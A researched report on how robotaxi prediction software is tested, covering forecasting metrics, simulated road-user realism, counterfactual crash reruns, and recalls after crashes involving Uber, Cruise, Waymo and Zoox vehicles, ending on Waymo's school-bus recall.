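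The 0.90 correlation is impressive for so small a sample, but Bench2Drive's score measures more than safety. Progress alone correlated with the score at 0.83, and collision avoidance at only 0.45, partly because all eight systems already scored above 97% on avoiding collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute that ranking to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. The systems also differed in their sensors and training data, so the correlation can't be attributed to the planned paths alone.

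### Waymo's contrary result

Most of these studies compare different designs, but a developer usually wants to know whether the next version of its own model is better than the last. The most relevant evidence for that question comes from Waymo. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained models of one design at many sizes on 5.6 million miles of human driving. The models forecast eight road users at once, including Waymo's own vehicle.

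The researchers then gave each model a little extra training to plan a route, adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, and tested them in 30-second driving simulations. Some of the traffic was recorded, and some was simulated agents that could react. A run failed if the vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. As the models got larger and received more training, both forecast errors and failures decreased.

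Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop results can be a good proxy for closed-loop ones, and suggest that earlier studies failed to find this because they changed too many things at once. This is a good reason to use forecast scores to guide development within one family of models. But larger models may be better at both forecasting and driving, so the result doesn't prove that better forecasts caused the better driving. The failure count also includes runs that were too slow or too fast, and collisions alone might follow a different curve.

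The pattern may not hold for every design. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also varied the amount of training data and found that open-loop errors kept falling along a power law, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving.

### Changing a forecast inside the model

Separating cause from correlation requires changing the forecast and leaving everything else alone. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal numbers where another vehicle would go and where the model itself planned to go. They then altered the numbers for the other vehicle to represent a different future position.

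When researchers altered the forecasts inside three models, the plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model that imitates human drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a leading trajectory predictor. These internal forecasts seem to influence plans at least some of the time. In most cases, though, the researchers invented a conflict to see whether the plan would avoid it. Only 34 cases involved correcting a mistaken forecast, and the researchers used a probe to read the new plans instead of having the models carry them out.

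Jeon and colleagues also looked at simulated collisions. The imitation model's signal for the nearby vehicle became clearly concentrated only in the last second before impact, too late to avoid the collision. An average over thousands of forecasts from uneventful driving could easily hide that fault.

### What would settle the matter

Forecast scores are still useful for finding faults before a predictor controls a car, and weighting the errors can help engineers locate those faults. When Ivanovic and Pavone grouped the errors of the predictor Trajectron++ by how much each road user influenced the car's plan, its most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles with the most influence, but it did worse on pedestrians with a moderate influence.

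After a simulated crash, an engineer can rerun the scene with the other driver's true path in place of the forecast. If the vehicle still crashes, as it did six times with the simpler planner in *Closing the Loop*, better forecasts alone won't prevent the crash.

A developer could test whether better scores mean safer driving by changing only the predictor and keeping the planner, sensors and computer fixed. It would need about 29 versions of the predictor to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, while most of these studies used seven or eight systems. Some versions should have deliberate faults, such as overconfident probabilities, or errors of equal size that point into the robotaxi's lane or away from it.

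Every version of the software would face the same traffic conflicts in simulation, with other road users that react realistically. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 4% and a 2% collision rate, the test needs roughly 1,100 scenes per version, or fewer if the analysis compares the versions scene by scene. The developer should report collisions, near misses and progress separately, so that faster driving can't offset extra crashes in a combined score.

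A developer could randomly assign two software versions that had both passed its safety tests to robotaxis in the same city. It could then compare rates of hard braking and close passes, since crashes would be too rare to compare. No robotaxi company appears to have published an experiment like this, although Waymo has most of what it would need. If calibration or weighted error predicted collisions, developers would have good reason to include that measure in their safety cases. If no forecast score did, the scores would still help engineers find faults, but they would be poor evidence that the software was safe to launch.

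## Do simulated road users behave enough like real ones?

In a simulated test of a new predictor, the other drivers and pedestrians also follow a model of how people behave. If these simulated road users are more polite than real people, a robotaxi that pushes its way into traffic will look safe. If they never do anything odd, a predictor that can't cope with odd behaviour will look accurate.

### Replaying recorded traffic

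The simplest method is log replay, in which every other road user repeats the movements that a vehicle's sensors recorded. The behaviour is real, but it was a response to the vehicle that made the recording. If new software drives 2 metres per second more slowly than the old version, the robotaxi will be 16 metres behind its recorded position after eight seconds. A car that was following 12 metres behind will have driven through it, and the simulator will count a collision that a real driver would have prevented by slowing down.

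For this reason, replayed road users seem much more aggressive than real ones, as *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out. A developer can discard the collisions that a real person would have avoided, but identifying them requires a model of how people react.

Replay can also make software look safer than it is. If a pedestrian jumped back from the original vehicle, she jumps back in every replay, even if the vehicle arrives half a second later under the new software, when she might have decided to cross.

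### Agents that react

A simulated agent is a model of a road user that moves and reacts in a simulation. Older agents follow simple rules, such as braking to keep a set gap from the vehicle ahead. Montali and colleagues call these agents "overly accommodating". When a robotaxi cuts in front of them, they always make room.

Newer agents are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Each one predicts its own next movement, makes it, then predicts again from the updated scene. These agents are closely related to the software they help to test. According to Montali and colleagues, every team in Waymo's first competition for simulated agents built mainly on existing motion forecasters.

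This makes the test partly circular. Suppose that in the training recordings, 1 in 200 drivers edging out of a driveway stop halfway across the lane, but in the next city the company plans to enter, 1 in 20 do. The predictor and the simulated agents learn from the same recordings, so both learn a rate of 0.5%. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the agents stop halfway about 50 times, which matches the predicted rate, so the predictor passes a calibration check. In 10,000 real encounters in the new city, drivers would stop halfway about 500 times. Running more simulations would make the developer more confident without exposing the error.

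Developers can reduce the overlap by training the agents on recordings from other places or with a different method. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes agents that learn mostly by practising against each other. Such agents probably have different blind spots from a predictor that imitates recordings, so testing with both kinds of agent should expose more faults. But agents can differ from the predictor and still behave unlike real people, so developers need recordings from the new city's streets to tell which is more accurate.

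### How Waymo's benchmark scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public test of simulated road users. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and a map, and produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The test set has 44,920 scenes. Each scene has only one real continuation, so the score measures how much probability the simulator assigned to that continuation.

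For a feature such as speed, the scoring program sorts the values from a road user's 32 simulated futures into bins. It then finds $p_t$, the share of simulated values in the same bin as the real value at time *t*, and takes the geometric mean over the *T* moments:

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

The overall score is a weighted average of these results over all features *j* and scenes *i*:

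$$\text{realism} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j w_j\, m_{ij}$$

The original version had nine features, covering speed and acceleration, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road. Collisions and leaving the road counted double. The version described in Waymo's *Sim Agents* adds a feature for running red lights.

The program pools the eight seconds, so a simulated car doesn't lose marks for braking a second earlier than the real one. Pooling also means that even a perfect copy of the real future scores less than 1. For example, if a car spends half the time in one speed bin and half in another, 32 exact copies give $p_t = 0.5$ throughout and a speed score of 0.5.

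Waymo isn't holding a formal competition in 2026, but it says on its *Challenges* page that the leaderboards remain open. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists many of the 2025 scores, and two other papers report slightly higher ones.

| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same speed and heading | 0.399 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 |
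| RLFTSim | 0.7857 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |
| A copy of the real future | 0.833 |

The last figure comes from a 2024 paper and may have been calculated with a slightly different formula from the current one. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7867 for its own model, but that score assumes full marks for obeying traffic lights. The table uses the lower figure for that model from *AutoWorld* (2026).

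The leading simulators score within about 0.001 of each other, a difference too small to matter to a robotaxi developer, and fairly close to the practical maximum. Ahmadi and colleagues write that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the measure, so scores near the maximum don't show that simulated people behave almost like real ones.

Ahmadi and colleagues' own experiment gives some reason to agree. They trained an existing simulator to raise its realism score, which rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830 on the validation scenes, while the average error of the closest simulated future grew by about a centimetre. When they instead rewarded the agents for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the realism score fell to 0.7786.

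*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* found a similar conflict. An imitation-trained simulator had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more and completed fewer tasks than self-play agents, which scored 0.725. On another benchmark, nuPlan, *AutoWorld* reports a collision rate of 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. Real traffic has far fewer collisions, so when a robotaxi crashes in simulation, the simulated driver may be at fault.

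### Rare behaviour

A simulator can do well on this benchmark without reproducing rare behaviour, and may even score higher by leaving it out. For example, 1,000 scenes might each contain one driver, one of whom hits something without any warning in the preceding second. A simulator that never produces such a crash gets a collision score of 1 in 999 scenes and 0 in the other, averaging 0.999. A simulator that gives each driver the correct 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing gets 0.999 in 999 scenes and 0.001 in the other, averaging 0.998.

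The more accurate simulator scores lower because the benchmark averages probabilities across scenes, not their logarithms. Negative log-likelihood would give an infinite penalty to the simulator that ruled out the crash. Thirty-two futures are also too few to show such rare events reliably, since a simulator with the right odds would produce no crash in about 97% of scenes.

In the first competition, several teams designed their methods to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues object that real traffic includes distracted drivers, and that deleting simulated crashes afterwards can hide crashes the automated vehicle caused. They also acknowledge that Waymo's dataset has few examples of extreme behaviour.

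Like Argoverse 2, the benchmark leaves out road users who appear partway through a scene. In longer simulations, the streets gradually empty because nobody replaces the road users who leave. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) argues that this inflates safety scores because there are fewer road users to collide with.

Some researchers try to produce rare behaviour on demand. Lu and colleagues gave each simulated road user adjustable settings for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. The speed and acceleration settings had strong effects, but the safety setting had a much weaker effect because near-collisions are rare in the data. In an early version, turning up the preference for lower speeds made 76% of the agents stall. The finished model scored only 0.7145 for realism, so they gave up some realism for control.

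Other methods generate crashes directly. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two existing generators with reconstructions of real crashes in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*. Real drivers braked increasingly hard before impact, while the generated drivers mostly sped up. If a robotaxi fails a test against such drivers, the crash may have been unavoidable, and engineers who try to correct the failure could make the robotaxi needlessly timid.

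Peng and colleagues built a generator that finds a similar real crash in a small library and adapts its timing to a new scene. The simulated drivers brake before impact much as real ones do, and the mix of crash types is closer to the real mix. Some of that match comes from the generator's inputs, which included real crash trajectories and statistics on crash types. Still, copying the last seconds of real crashes seems a better starting point than inventing drivers who try to hit the robotaxi.

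### Waymo's World Model and its automated critic

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates whole scenes, including what the vehicle's cameras and lidar would detect (Waymo, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can change the robotaxi's driving, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

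Building the simulator on Genie 3 helps with objects and weather that no fleet has recorded. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos, so the simulator may also have fewer of the gaps found in Waymo's own recordings. But realistic images don't guarantee realistic reactions. If an engineer specifies what a pedestrian does, the realism of her behaviour depends on the engineer; otherwise, it depends on what the model has learned about people.

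Waymo says engineers can use the simulator to test whether a robotaxi that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. The answer depends on how the other, simulated driver responds. The announcement includes many videos but no figures on how closely simulated people match real ones.

Waymo's automated critic is a model that searches driving logs for poor or unusual driving and evaluates its quality. When it flags a problem in on-road driving, Waymo generates a better alternative and uses it as training data. Engineers then test the revised software in the simulator, and the critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo says the critic and the simulator also provide the rewards and penalties for training by trial and error.

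The critic, the simulator and the driving software share Waymo's Foundation Model, so all three could make the same mistake. If the model underestimates how often drivers stop halfway out of a driveway, the robotaxi may predict too confidently that a driver will keep moving, the simulated drivers may seldom stop there, and the critic may not flag an early swerve as a mistake. Waymo adapts the model separately for each task, which could remove some of the shared errors. It also says that most of its recordings now come from driverless operation, so they include people's reactions to its own vehicles, but neither fact shows how much error remains.

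Waymo gives no figures for how often the critic misses bad driving. It could estimate this by having people review a random sample of the clips the critic passed. If they found no serious faults in 3,000 clips, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 passed clips contained a serious fault. That would tell outsiders more than they know today, though it would still allow for up to 10,000 missed faults among 10 million passed clips.

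### Rerunning fatal crashes

Counterfactual simulation means rerunning a recorded event with something changed, such as the driver. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used it on 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona. They reconstructed the movements of those involved and replaced one driver with Waymo's software. For some crashes they tried the software in each role, for a total of 91 simulations.

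| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The first row provides little evidence about prediction, because software that doesn't speed or run red lights, and can't be drunk, won't start most of these conflicts. The second row is a better test because someone else still makes the mistake. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind.

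The results depend on the assumption that the other person would have moved the same way whether a human or the software was driving the car. That is reasonable for a driver who ran a red light without looking, but less so for one who saw the car and misjudged its speed. The choice of crashes is a bigger limitation. The study included only crashes in which human driving ended in a death, so it couldn't find crashes that the software would cause and a person would avoid.

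In 2022 Scanlon and three colleagues compared the software with NIEON, Waymo's model of a driver who never looks away, in 16 of the conflicts that required a response. The software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON 10. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the software is better than a driver like NIEON, but the results suggest that the two perform similarly.

Aurora has made a similar claim about trucks. It simulated fatal crashes from 2018 to 2022 on the interstate between Dallas and Houston and said that its software would have avoided them. The claim is easiest to believe for crashes where a tired or speeding truck driver started the conflict. Where a car cut in front of the truck, the outcome depends on how the car's driver is assumed to behave and how quickly a loaded truck can stop.

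### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the collision happened at about 8:30 a.m., just after the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The car was driving at 17 mph past five vehicles queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

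Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The Robot Report called this difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Waymo also didn't name the model or give its response time. The model was probably NIEON, since the published tests of Waymo's newer model, ReD, included no pedestrians.

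Waymo's comparison is plausible if both drivers approach at 17 mph. Under steady braking, a car's speed at impact is

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

where $v_0$ is its starting speed, *a* its deceleration and *d* the distance over which it brakes. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the Waymo car braked for about 3.2 metres and the modelled human for about 1.2. At 17 mph, the human would need to start braking only about a quarter of a second later than the software to produce that difference. A computer could easily be that much faster than an attentive person.

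But a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Suppose she came into view 6.5 metres ahead, which would give the modelled human a delay of 0.7 seconds before braking and the software a delay of 0.44. Lower approach speeds would then have had these results:

| Approach speed | Attentive human hits at | Waymo's software hits at |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
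| 15 mph | 9 mph | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | 5 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

In this calculation, a human who approached 3 mph more slowly would have done about as well as the software did. The exact figures depend on the assumed delay and braking, except for the software's result at 15 mph. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at 15 mph within the same distance, because 15² is less than 17² − 6². The calculation leaves out the girl's movement, and a slower car would have reached the spot later, when she might have been out of its path.

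The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone, on a stretch with a 25 mph limit. The car was well below that limit, and many human drivers might have gone faster. But Waymo compared its software with a fully attentive driver, not an ordinary one. Before any sensor could have tracked the girl, such a driver might have seen the queue outside a school at drop-off time and expected a child to get out.

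NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and examines how the software is meant to behave around school zones and whether it obeys speed limits there. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB says it was in the queue. The difference matters because a driver might be more ready for a child to get out of a parked car than out of one waiting in traffic.

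Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that critics, including labour leaders, called for suspending Waymo's service. The NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March without naming a probable cause, and neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December.

Investigators could test Waymo's comparison by measuring how fast people drive along that street on school mornings. The comparison is fair if careful drivers usually pass the queue at 17 mph. If they slow to 12 mph, Waymo modeled an attentive driver's quick reactions but left out the caution that would have prevented the collision.

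## Prediction errors that testing missed: the crash and recall record

Six crashes between 2018 and 2026 are some of the best public evidence of how software that passes its developer's tests can still misjudge a person on the street. Federal investigators had the vehicle's full data for the first crash. The other five led to recalls, so the public account of them comes mainly from the companies that built the software.

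### A pedestrian with no past

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental software was driving a Volvo SUV through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles an hour. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies, but she was looking down at where she had put her phone.

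The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
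| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software based each forecast on the object's past positions and on a goal typical of its category. The software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's category changed, the software discarded its past positions and started again. It therefore never used the simplest clue, that the woman had been moving steadily across the road for several seconds.

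Even a correct label might not have been enough. Uber hadn't included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian, although the software could forecast such a crossing from the pedestrian's speed if the label stayed the same.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay would not have mattered if the software had forecast the collision earlier. From 44 miles an hour, the SUV needed about 41 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. It still had about 50 metres when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, so a correct forecast even then could have prevented the crash.

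Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators had encountered jaywalkers while testing, and its training course used motorized dummies to teach operators to watch for them, but the software's design did not account for jaywalkers. Uber's crash record gave little warning, because another vehicle had hit the Uber vehicle in 33 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake without the delay. When Uber reran the crash in simulation, the new version correctly predicted the crossing and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

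That result shows that the new software could handle this particular crash. Volvo ran a broader test of its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle, and its system avoided her in 17, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### A driver in the wrong lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left when an oncoming car approached in a lane for buses and right turns, going about 40 mph where the limit was 25. Cruise's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The oncoming car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

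Cruise argued that its software had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to cause a serious collision. That may be true if the forecast was reasonable, but the forecast seems to have relied heavily on the lane the car was in. A car can take a street corner with a 10-metre radius at only about 20 miles an hour, even near the limit of its grip, so this driver would have had to brake hard for at least 15 metres before turning. The car's speed was evidence that it might not turn, and the robotaxi needed a plan for both possibilities. Cruise didn't say what probability its software gave to the car going straight.

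The affected software release was three weeks old. Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced their service area until it released an update on 6 July. Cruise determined that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

### A bus with a hidden front

Cruise's next recall over a prediction error followed a crash in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when an articulated bus pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise robotaxi. The software at first detected both sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus then slowed, the software wrongly inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The robotaxi braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

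In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise explained that the fault occurred only if the software detected both sections of the bus and then stopped detecting the front one, and the bus braked within a few seconds. A scenario library could easily include dozens of braking buses without that sequence. Cruise had introduced the fault in a release on 12 January, so its cars drove with it for 70 days before the crash.

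### A pickup towed backwards

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a central turn lane, at an angle that left the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

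Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have predicted the towed pickup's motion incorrectly, but did not describe the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the truck, as a towed vehicle normally does.

The second crash is more troubling than the first because cars in a fleet run much the same software. If one car mispredicts how an object will move, the next probably will too. Two human drivers would be less likely to make the same unusual mistake minutes apart.

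### Too sure about the driveway

The creeping car in Las Vegas was ordinary by comparison. Predicting that it might pull out was reasonable, but Zoox's software was too confident that it would.

The affected software had been on the road since 1 August 2024, 250 days before the crash. According to Zoox's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the company confirmed the root cause on 11 April, three days after the crash. That day it began testing an update in simulation and on vehicles with human drivers. The update passed Zoox's safety clearance process on 15 April, and every affected vehicle on public roads had it by 17 April.

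### An officer hidden from view

In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles because they might not obey people directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says this appears to be its entire fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

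The Chinese news report *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (界面, 2026) summarizes NHTSA's description of the defect, in which a car might stop for an officer's hand signal but fail to stay stopped. The recall covers software older than an update of 17 September, and Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November.

A person who stops for an officer normally assumes the instruction still holds when a van passes between them. Neither news report explains whether Waymo's software failed to retain the signal or inferred that the officer had finished.

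A crash in Austin in May 2026 shows how dangerous misreading a police officer can be, although it may not be the crash behind the recall. According to Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), police officers were directing traffic at an intersection. The Waymo car stopped, then drove in after the cross traffic cleared, just as another car entered at an officer's direction. The two cars collided, and both needed towing. In the account, Waymo doesn't mention whether an officer had signalled to its car.

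In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan argues that driving involves social behaviour as well as rules, and expects companies to solve such cases "recall by recall". That would be a poor way to learn if each recall requires a crash first.

### Which errors were about intention?

To separate misread intentions from other mistakes, it helps to ask whether the right forecast depended on what somebody had decided to do.

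| Crash | Main failure | Did the forecast depend on someone's intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Wrong category, which also erased past positions | Hardly, since the woman was already walking across |
| Cruise, 2022 | A rule-breaker | Yes, on whether the driver would turn |
| Cruise, 2023 | A hidden cue, the front of the bus | No, since the visible half was slowing |
| Waymo, 2023 | An unusual object | No, since nobody was driving the pickup |
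| Zoox, 2025 | Overconfidence | Yes, on whether the driver would pull out |
| Waymo, 2026 | A hidden cue, the officer | Yes, on what the officer wanted the car to do |

Only three of the six cases were mainly failures to read intention. The Uber crash began with a perception failure, and the bus and pickup crashes came from poor modelling of physical motion. Detection can also fail without a prediction error. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentions an earlier Waymo recall over how its cars detected and responded to poles.

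These failures require different tests. Engineers can test whether software tracks a towed pickup without knowing any psychology, but to test a forecast about the driver in the driveway, they need to know how often real drivers stop in that situation.

In the Uber, pickup and two Cruise crashes, projecting the other road user's observed motion would probably have worked better than the software's forecast. The woman kept walking, the pickup kept sliding along at its odd angle, the rear of the bus was slowing, and the speeding car went straight. Extrapolation would fail in many other situations, including the Las Vegas driveway, so it can't replace more sophisticated predictors. But these crashes are a reason to compare those predictors' forecasts with a simple physical projection and make the vehicle more cautious when the two disagree.

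The Uber, bus and officer crashes also raise the question of how long software should rely on earlier observations. Uber's software discarded its record of the woman's movements too readily. Cruise's kept relying on an assumption about a part of the bus it could no longer see, and Waymo's apparently stopped following an instruction after losing sight of the officer. Waymo's public forecasting benchmark would probably miss such faults, because it supplies tracks that an offline system has already cleaned up. To find them, a tester would need to run the full perception system and hide or relabel people partway through a scene.

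### What a few days of checking can show

The four older recall reports include enough dates to compare how long each fault was on the road with how quickly the company fixed it.

| Crash | Time from first affected release to crash | Time from crash to complete fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2022 | 21 days | 33 days |
| Cruise, March 2023 | 70 days | 2 days |
| Waymo, December 2023 | About 21 months | 32 days |
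| Zoox, April 2025 | 250 days | 9 days |

Speed is valuable when a known fault could injure someone tomorrow. But a few days of driving says almost nothing about whether a fix works. Suppose Zoox's old software caused one such crash every 250 days. The chance of driving for four days without one, even if the update did nothing, would be

$$e^{-4/250} \approx 0.98$$

The same fleet would need about 750 crash-free days to show with 95% confidence that the new software had a lower crash rate than the old one. Zoox therefore had to rely mainly on simulation and analysis.

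Simulation can quickly show that the software no longer fails in the recorded scene or in thousands of variations, in which engineers change the creeping car's speed, its stopping point and the robotaxi's approach. The result depends on whether the simulated drivers hesitate as real ones do. The team also has to check for new faults, since a less confident predictor might make the robotaxi brake for cars that are only waiting and cause someone to hit it from behind.

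Cruise's bus crash shows why searching for new faults matters. An update had created the fault, and 70 days passed before the crash exposed it. Yet Cruise installed its fix on every vehicle two days after the crash, while it was still evaluating the update and working out when the fault could occur. It finished investigating four days later. Cruise could instead have kept its cars well back from articulated buses until it finished the evaluation.

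Waymo's failures in construction zones are another warning, although they didn't involve misread intentions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes software that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo finished installing the fix at the end of June 2026. According to Rivers, Waymo's cars were then involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The causes may have been different, but the fix evidently didn't solve the wider problem.

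Uber took longer to return to the road after Tempe. It waited nine months and then limited its cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. Such limits let a company learn whether a fix works while reducing the harm if it doesn't.

### Rare and minor?

Developers reply that these events are rare and seldom serious. Waymo called the badly towed pickup "exceptionally rare" and stressed that both impacts were minor. Cruise said it had recorded one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, and that police considered the other driver most at fault. A single incident leaves the true risk very uncertain. After the November 2026 recalls, Claims Journal reported that Waymo says its technology greatly reduces crashes that cause injuries.

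The reply is somewhat persuasive. Human drivers misjudge each other every day, and the insurance institute's comparison found that Waymo had far fewer injury crashes than they do. A recall for one unusual situation doesn't overturn that finding.

But a fleet meets rare situations more often as it grows. The pickup recall covered 444 vehicles and the November 2026 recall covered 4,488. If each car drives about as much as before, a situation that the smaller fleet met once a year will occur about every five weeks in the larger one. There may also be many kinds of rare situation. If there are 1,000 kinds and each occurs once in 100 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will meet about 40 of them a week. Most would probably pass without a crash, but the developer can't dismiss them all by showing that each kind is rare.

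Low severity is also weak reassurance, because the harm from a mistaken forecast depends on what the car hits and at what relative speed. The Waymo cars hit a pickup moving in the same direction at a similar speed, but a car traveling at 44 miles an hour can kill a pedestrian whose path it forecasts wrongly.

### Failures outside the record

These crashes can't show what share of prediction errors testing catches. Six failures on the road could mean that tests caught 99% of 600 faults or only 40% of 10. A fault that an engineer finds before release produces no recall, and a wrong prediction on the road may leave no public record if the other driver brakes in time.

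Regulators know they don't see every incident. When NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, it judged that the likelihood of similar earlier incidents was "high".

Whether a known failure becomes a recall can also depend on negotiation. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that NHTSA had suggested filing a recall for the left-turn crash and that the company had agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Waymo discussed the pickup crashes with NHTSA on five dates before it decided to file. If NHTSA had been less persistent, both cases might be missing from the recall record.

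None of the four older recall reports describes the tests that the faulty software had passed. NHTSA could ask companies whether their scenario library contained a similar situation before the crash and, if so, why the software passed. The answer would help engineers decide whether to fill a gap in the library or find out how the simulation differed from the street.

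## How a change to intent prediction led Waymo cars past school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo wrote that the fault appeared with a software release that changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents".

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop, in both directions on most undivided roads, and wait until the bus driver turns off the signals, because the bus may be hiding children who are crossing in front of it.

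### A courtesy rule and a changed estimate

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. This is a sensible courtesy, since one badly placed robotaxi can hold up a whole busload of people. The recall report implies the following sequence:

1. The car stopped for the school bus, or began to.
2. The software estimated what the bus and other nearby vehicles intended to do.
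3. From that estimate, it concluded that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It gave more weight to clearing the way than to staying put.
5. The car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

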